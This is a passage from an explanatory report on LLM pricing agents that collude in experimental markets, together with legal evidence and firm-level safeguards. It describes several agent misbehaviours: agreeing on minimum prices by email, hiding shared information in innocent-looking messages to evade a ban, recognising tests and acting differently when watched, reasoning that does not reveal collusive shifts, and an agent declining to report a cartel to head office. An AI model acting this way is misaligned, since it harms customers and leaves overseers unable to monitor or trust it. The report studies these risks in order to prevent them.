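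Keppo and colleagues argue that researchers should measure prices, because high prices harm customers whatever caused them. That harm is a good reason for an authority to investigate. But if a court accepted Sethi's argument that software which rewards and punishes rivals is evidence of agreement, it would need to know how an agent responds to a price cut. Tran and Yu's audit is close to the test Sethi proposed. Based on their results, most of the untrained models would pass it, even some that charged very high prices.

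### The Moltbook thread

In February 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, discussed the advantages of forming cartels. Prompers and colleagues cite the thread in their advice to businesses. The thread shows that agents can produce arguments for price fixing outside research simulations, but it is weak evidence of what a firm's pricing agent would do.

A post on a forum does not set a price or commit a firm to anything. A person can tell an agent what to post, and a language model will generate arguments for many positions if the conversation leads that way. In experiments, where researchers can compare what agents write with the prices they set, the two often differ. Tran and Yu found that most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. The thread would matter much more if a firm's agent had read it and then quoted it to a competitor.

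### What the simulations leave out

Most of these experimental markets had a few sellers, one kind of product and fixed costs. Except in the auctions, demand usually came from formulas rather than customers. In a real market, a bakery that thinks its flour is too expensive can bargain, buy from another city or complain to the wholesaler's manager, and persistently high prices may attract new sellers.

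The chat channels are also artificial. A firm has little reason to connect its pricing agent directly to a competitor's. An agent in a simulation has few things to do and may take the presence of a channel as a hint to use it. Agrawal and colleagues expected capable models to treat the channel in their experiment as an implicit nudge towards collusion. The agents' instructions were also unusually narrow. Most told them to maximise profit and did not mention the law.

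Some agents recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered withholding money from a customer because the customer was not real. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the solo vending test and remembered details from the paper about it, including how the simulation calculates demand. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were part of the test. An agent may collude more readily than it would in a real market if it thinks nobody will suffer, or less readily if it thinks researchers are watching.

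The price-only experiments are also weak evidence about the best models now available, since Lee used the cheapest ones and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer used GPT-4. Some evidence comes from real markets, but it concerns older kinds of pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after two local competitors both adopted such software but not when only one did.

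### What a court could use as evidence

If people had run the firms, the agents would have left courts with very different evidence:

| What the agents did | Nearest earlier case |
|---|---|
| Agreed by email to charge at least $2.15 | The poster sellers on Amazon |
| Told only their rivals what they would charge | The estate agents' dinner in *Foley* |
| Matched prices on a public board | The petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard |
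| Watched rivals' prices and wrote private notes | The same petrol stations, with internal documents |

The vending emails would be the strongest evidence. Sol proposed a minimum price and the others accepted it, which would be illegal per se in the United States if the firms were responsible for their agents. Sol's undercutting would not be a defence, because Section 1 condemns the agreement itself. It would not help under European law either. Sol charged $2.14 because it knew the others would charge $2.15, which is a very clear example of using a rival's plans to set a price.

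GPT-5.5 never accepted a proposal, which would usually protect its firm in the United States. In the EU, the firm would be safer if its agent had also clearly refused, because silence can count as assent when a firm knows about a proposal.

The emails might also be evidence of what people knew. A manager who received Sol's complaint would have learned that the agents had agreed on a minimum price. If the manager sent a noncommittal reply and left the agent running, the firm could hardly claim later that it had known nothing. But Opus said it would not report Sol to head office, and if none of the agents reports a cartel, managers may not hear about it until someone reads the logs. *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* (Ghaemi) also reports that agents can conceal what they share.

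Announcements like those in the three-seller simulation are harder to judge. Each agent stated its own price and asked for nothing in return. If only competitors could read the statements, a court might infer an invitation and its acceptance, as in *Foley*. If customers could also read them and buy at the new price immediately, the statements would look more like ordinary price announcements.

The experiments by Keppo and colleagues and by Lee would give a court evidence of parallel prices, which are generally lawful without other evidence of an agreement. A plaintiff would probably quote the agents' notes. In Lee's experiment, DeepSeek's notes used words such as "collude" or "collusion" in 34% of its turns, Gemini's in 23% and Claude's in 21%. But rivals never saw the notes, so they were not communication between firms. The notes are also unreliable as an explanation of prices. GPT used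 those words in only 0.1% of its turns, yet the all-GPT markets had the highest average price.

Lee's Gemini firms opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, and the Claude firms always opened at exactly 2.50. If four human managers launched a product at the same unusual price on the same day, an investigator would suspect that they had talked. With AI agents, the investigator would first have to check whether the firms had used the same model and similar instructions, which could produce identical prices without any communication.

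## Safeguards that can be built into a firm's agents

In several experiments, agents agreed on minimum prices after researchers gave them a profit target and a way to write to their competitors. A real firm decides what its agent can see, whom it can contact and who checks its work. Software outside the language model can enforce some safeguards, such as a block on certain addresses, but others, such as an instruction not to collude, work only if the model follows them.

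### Limits on what an agent can see

A firm can keep rivals' confidential prices from its pricing agent by giving it only the firm's own costs, stock and sales, and prices that the public can look up. The firm could then show a court that no rival's plans reached the agent, which would help rebut the *Anic* presumption. The RealPage decree imposes a similar limit on a vendor. The CMA tells firms that they may need to audit the input data and statistical methods of a pricing tool, including one they buy from someone else. A firm that rents its agent would need a contractual right to do this.

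These limits don't stop agents from reaching high prices by tracking public prices. A firm could hide public prices from its agent too, but then the agent might keep charging $20 for flour after a rival cut its price to $18. Hiding public prices might also raise prices across the whole market, as happened with Australian petrol.

### The petrol chain that lost sight of its rivals

Australia's five major petrol retailers used to send the prices at all their stations to a company called Informed Sources every 15 or 30 minutes. Each retailer could see the others' prices on the company's platform, but drivers could not. The Australian competition authority took them to court in 2014, alleging that a retailer could use the platform to propose a price rise, watch the response and quickly withdraw the rise if too few others followed.

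The case ended in two settlements in December 2015. According to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals*, Coles agreed to leave the platform for five years. The other four could stay, but Informed Sources had to make its data available to outsiders, such as consumer app developers. Informed Sources began collecting Coles's prices by hand, so the four could still follow Coles's prices closely, but Coles could no longer follow theirs.

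*Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) estimates that margins then rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, increases of about 50%. Coles lost a third of its market share and its profits rose by only 4%, while its rivals' profits rose by 38 to 77%. The final version appeared in an economics journal in 2025. Two of the researchers had worked on the case for the authority and a third for 7-Eleven, one of the retailers.

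The earlier flour example shows why losing data can raise prices. Both wholesalers earned more when A committed to $22 and B responded with $21. A makes much the same commitment if it can't see B's price and changes its own only once a week, while B responds at once. As in Australia, the firm that can't see its rival's price charges more, loses customers and gains less than its rival.

This is a good reason not to limit only one firm's data, but it doesn't show that sharing among all five was harmless. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne later studied seven years of Melbourne petrol prices and found that the retailers had used the platform to coordinate, which raised margins by about 30%. A court that adopted Sethi's idea of withholding rivals' past prices from pricing software should therefore apply it to every large seller.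 A firm acting alone would do better to block confidential data and let its agent read public prices.

### Limits on messages

A firm can route its agent's messages through a separate program, often called a gateway, that delivers them only to approved addresses. This would have prevented the vending machine cartels from forming by email. It would not stop an agent from signalling through its public prices or passing plans through a supplier.

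A complete block on messages to competitors also has a drawback, because competitors sometimes trade with each other. A wholesaler whose mill has broken down may need to buy flour from a rival. The OECD warns that overly strict rules on information sharing can discourage legitimate cooperation and make markets less efficient. But sharing information usually does more good when it reaches customers, so blocking messages between rivals should do less damage than blocking messages between buyers and sellers.

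When competing firms need to trade with each other, the gateway can replace free text with a form that has fields only for the product, quantity, delivery date and price of one order. The wholesaler can then buy flour from its rival, but neither agent can mention what its firm will charge bakeries in January.

A form also makes it harder to hide messages. The CMA describes an experiment in which agents that had been told not to share information learned to conceal it in an innocent-looking message about the weather. Agents can also hide codes in numbers, but a form can limit this by restricting the values it accepts. A price between $15.00 and $24.99 can take 1,000 values, but only 100 if the form requires steps of ten cents. Rounding would change the price by at most five cents a sack. Two agents could still spread a longer message over several orders.

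### Telling an agent not to collude

The CMA suggests that firms consider putting explicit anti-collusion constraints in a language model's instructions. Adding them takes almost no effort, but an agent that has also been told to maximise profit may not follow them.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested safeguards against collusion in markets where two firms' agents each chose how much of two products to make. Prices fell as total output rose. The agents could not message each other, but they could still divide the market by each leaving one product mostly to the other. One group of agents had no rule against this. A second group had a notice in their prompts that banned collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. A third group faced automatic monitoring and fines.

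The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 based on how much more the firms had divided the market than competing firms would. For example, if one firm could make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs, each would devote about 64% of its output to its cheaper product if they competed. The run would count as severe if either firm devoted more than about 84% of its output to one product.

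| 90 runs of each kind | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban made almost no difference on average. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok 4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

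*Position* (2026), a conference paper that argues for certifying pricing agents, tested several ways of stopping a small version of DeepSeek-R1 from colluding. Pairs of agents set prices for 300 rounds without exchanging messages. Each unit cost $1.00. Competing firms would have charged $1.47 and a cartel $1.93.

| What the researchers did | Average price | Share of possible cartel gain |
|---|---|---|
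| Told the agents to maximise profit | $1.67 | 44% |
| Also told them the government was monitoring their behaviour | $1.62 | 28% |
| Also told them to avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19% |
| Told them to avoid collusion and defined a cartel | $2.07 | 1% |
| Had another AI agent fine them | $1.64 | 39% |
| Adjusted the model's internal activity | $1.49 | 1% |

When the researchers told the agents to avoid collusion, the agents became worse at pricing, so customers paid more and the firms earned less. The margins of error are wide, but there is no sign that the instruction helped customers. The same instruction worked on GPT-5.4, a stronger model, whose average price fell from $1.55 to the competitive price of $1.47.

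Only the last method in the table brought DeepSeek's prices close to the competitive level. The researchers compared the model's internal activity at 50 moments that had led towards collusion and 50 that had led towards competition. Then, without retraining the model, they shifted its activity in the competitive direction whenever it reasoned about a price. A firm that rents a model normally can't do this. Adjusting only one firm's agent may also achieve little, since adjusting one agent out of three had no statistically significant effect on prices.

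A firm should therefore test an instruction on the model it uses. Neither study let agents write to each other, so the results also don't show whether GPT-5.4 would refuse a rival's offer to fix prices. A gateway can block such an offer whether or not the model follows its instructions.

### Monitoring with fines

In the third group of *Institutional AI* runs, an ordinary program checked the public results each round for firms that changed output together, stayed unusually similar in size, specialised in one product or dominated one. Each firm's prompt included its status and advice on how to restore it. A firm that kept offending received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round, and could eventually be suspended from the market. The program issued 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

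A fine deters collusion if the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it is at least equal to the extra profit. In the flour model, two wholesalers that both charge $22 earn $600 each, $200 more than they earn by competing. A fine of 35% of the $600 is $210, so it deters them only if they have at least a 95% chance of being caught. A fine of the full $600 deters them if the chance is at least one in three.

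This may help explain why fines did so little in the DeepSeek experiment. The researchers told the agent that issued the fines to keep them as small as possible, and the fines averaged about 4% of profit. In the flour model that would be $24, too little to deter anyone even if the fine were certain. The two experiments also used different AI models and kinds of market.

*Institutional AI* succeeded partly because it measured collusion by specialisation and dominance, the same two features its program punished. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could have learned to stay below the thresholds and keep prices high in another way. Profits were 16% lower than in the runs without a rule, but fines accounted for some of that drop, so it doesn't show how much customers gained.

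A firm could use such penalties on its own agent, since the fines in the experiment were only numbers in a prompt. But the firm would see only its own side of the market. If competitors set up a joint monitor, each would have to send it current output data, and they would need safeguards like those in the Agri Stats decree to avoid creating another unlawful exchange. A marketplace operator that already sees every seller's prices is better placed to run a monitor.

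### Human approval and logs

A firm can require an employee to approve certain actions, such as answering a competitor or agreeing to a minimum price, before the agent takes them. This catches obvious offers to collude that an agent might accept. It is less useful against a series of small price rises that each look reasonable.

The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. If an agent sends 400 messages a day and an employee spends two minutes on each, reading them all takes more than 13 hours. Reviewing only the riskiest 5% takes 40 minutes. If an employee approves a price after reading a rival's plans, it also becomes much harder for the firm to argue, as some travel agencies did in *Eturas*, that it was unaware of them. Reviewers therefore need the authority to reject an agent's action and enough training to know when they should.

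Logs let a firm find a problem and prove what happened, though they don't prevent it. In *Institutional AI*, every warning and fine was linked to the evidence and to the exact version of the rules, and a digital fingerprint would have revealed any later change to those rules. A firm could keep similar records of its agent's instructions, inputs, messages and approvals. It would have to protect these records carefully, since they would contain trade secrets, and accept that they could become evidence against it.

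An auditor can't rely on the agent's written reasoning. *Position* describes an experiment in which DeepSeek was made more or less collusive. Its prices changed a great deal, but none of seven AI judges could detect the shift from its reasoning. Employees would also struggle to read all the reasoning, since each result in the paper drew on about 12,000 records, each typically thousands of words or word fragments long. An auditor would learn more by comparing the agent's inputs with its prices and rerunning suspicious decisions.

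### Automatic refusal and reporting

*Eturas* makes silence risky for a firm that knows about a collusive message. A gateway can check incoming messages and answer suspicious ones with a standard refusal, which could count as public distancing. The gateway should also keep those messages from the pricing agent, because a refusal isn't convincing if the firm then follows the proposal.

Automatic reporting to an authority is harder to get right than automatic refusal. Suppose an agent receives 100,000 messages a year, of which ten propose collusion. A filter that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. A polite refusal that asks the sender to use the order form does little harm to an innocent supplier, but 1,000 mistaken reports would waste the authority's time and could damage the firm's relationships. It makes more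 sense for the filter to refuse at once and for a lawyer to decide what to report.

The lawyer has reasons to act quickly. The CMA recently extended its leniency policy to exchanges of sensitive information through a shared algorithm. It also offers up to £250,000 to people who report cartels, so an employee who finds the messages first might go directly to the authority.

### Certification before use

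The authors of *Position* want to require reasoning agents to pass a test before they make market decisions. They argue that instructions don't reliably show what such agents will do and that written reasoning doesn't reveal what they are doing, so firms should have to demonstrate competitive behaviour. They set out four principles for the test:

- It should be secret and change often, so that developers can't train models to pass it.
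- It should measure prices and profits, and fail agents that avoid cartel profits only by pricing badly.
- Agents should face varied opponents, including copies of themselves and programs known to collude or compete.
- The certificate should cover one fixed set of instructions and lapse if the firm adds to them or modifies the model.

The last condition matters because a firm could pass the test with an instruction telling its agent to avoid collusion, then delete the instruction. GPT-5.4 charged the competitive price with such an instruction and eight cents more without it.

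An agent might also recognise the test and behave better than usual, much as some Volkswagen cars reduced their emissions only during testing. The paper suggests examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised the test, since its written reasoning may not mention this.

One objection is that certification would hold software to a stricter standard than people, who may lawfully follow a rival's prices. The authors reply that the law tolerates this because people find tacit collusion difficult and unstable. Another reason is Turner's objection that no court can sensibly order a seller to ignore its rivals. Testing software in advance is easier than giving such an order to a manager, but the examiner would still have to decide how strongly an agent may respond to a rival's price.

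The examiner would also need to know the competitive price. In a simulation it can be calculated from a formula, but the paper acknowledges that in real markets nobody knows exactly how demand responds to price. A certificate for an agent that sells flour would therefore be only as reliable as the model of how much flour bakeries buy at each price. A test also couldn't rule out rare failures. An agent that makes no collusive offer in 1,000 test negotiations might still make one in about 0.3% of real negotiations, or about six in 2,000.

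### What Britain and Singapore ask of firms

The CMA doesn't require certification, but in its March 2026 guidance it says a traditional audit of an algorithm may not be enough and suggests "linguistic stress testing" of prompts. For example, a firm could tell its agent to "protect our margin" in one test and "win back customers" in another, and check whether either phrase makes it stop undercutting rivals.

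The Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore (CCS) talks about "compliance by design", which Jones Day's *AI and Antitrust in Singapore* (2026) describes as building testing, monitoring and governance controls into a system from the start. Galvez's *Singapore regulator says companies liable for AI antitrust harms* (2026) reports that CCS chief executive Alvin Koh thinks both suppliers and users of algorithms should be responsible for foreseeable harm. Koh also said there was little evidence so far of algorithmic collusion in Singapore.

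The regulator offers firms a free self-assessment toolkit, launched in September 2025. It has 49 questions and two technical tests, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Markets Toolkit Launched to Help Businesses Evaluate AI Technology*. One test ranks a model's inputs by how much they influence its output. CCS's *Fact Sheet* suggests that heavy reliance on a competitor's actions could be a sign of collusion, though a flour wholesaler that isn't colluding also responds to its rival's price. The tests don't work on language-model agents, so their owners can only answer the questions.

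CCS's *AIM Toolkit FAQ* recommends using the toolkit at least three times, for example before launch and after a major change in business policy. The regulator sees the results only if the firm later produces them. If the firm breaks the law in a way the toolkit was meant to prevent, good records could reduce its fine, so it should keep the original reports, its reasons for skipping any test and a note of what it did next. The CMA can also reduce a fine for adequate compliance steps, but the European Commission does not. Because firms assess themselves, a careless one can give itself good marks. India's competition authority has also asked firms to audit their own AI systems, using a six-step model, according to Digital Watch's *India's competition watchdog urges AI self-audits to prevent market distortions*.

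### Rules for a bakery's purchasing agent

The bakery chain from the earlier example buys paper bags from North, South and other suppliers. It could give its purchasing agent these rules:

| Subject | Rule | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The agent sees the bakery's own records, public prices and offers for the current order. It can't open the software vendor's notes on other clients. | Pooling of competitors' data, as alleged against RealPage |
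| Contacts | It can write only to approved suppliers. Messages from other bakery chains go to an employee. | One message between competitors can be enough (*T-Mobile*) |
| Topics | It uses a form for the current order and can't ask about other customers' prices or next quarter's. | Carrying plans between suppliers (the toy and football shirt cases) |
| Quotes | It can say it has a lower offer, but not from whom or how low. | Helping suppliers catch a member that cheats on a cartel |
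| Instructions | It must seek the lowest total cost and never help suppliers coordinate. | Instructions that make collusion foreseeable (*VM Remonts*) |
| Approval | An employee approves any term that depends on what other buyers or suppliers do. | Linked promises that form a rim (*Toys "R" Us*) |
| Refusal | The gateway holds suspicious messages, sends a standard refusal and alerts a lawyer. | Silence that looks like assent (*Eturas*) |
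| Logs | The bakery keeps all messages, inputs, approvals and versions of the instructions. | The presumption that a firm used what it received (*Anic*) |
| Tests | The bakery simulates 1,000 negotiations before launch and after every change to the model or instructions. It fixes any failure before use. | Ignoring a foreseeable risk (*VM Remonts*) |

The rule on quotes could cost the bakery money. In the earlier example, North cut its price to $94 a box after learning that South had offered $96. If North hears only that a lower offer exists and stops at $97, the bakery buys from South at $96 and pays $2,000 more for 1,000 boxes. The bakery might reasonably allow exact figures for products with many suppliers, where a cartel is less likely.

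Suppose South's agent offers bags at $102 and adds in a note that North will charge the same next quarter. The gateway passes on the $102 offer, holds back the note and replies that the bakery doesn't want information about other suppliers' plans. A lawyer sees the alert the next morning and searches the logs for anything the bakery's agent has told either supplier about the other. If the lawyer finds nothing, the bakery may be the victim of a cartel and can report the note. If the agent did pass North's plans to South before the bakery introduced these rules, the lawyer should consider applying for leniency.
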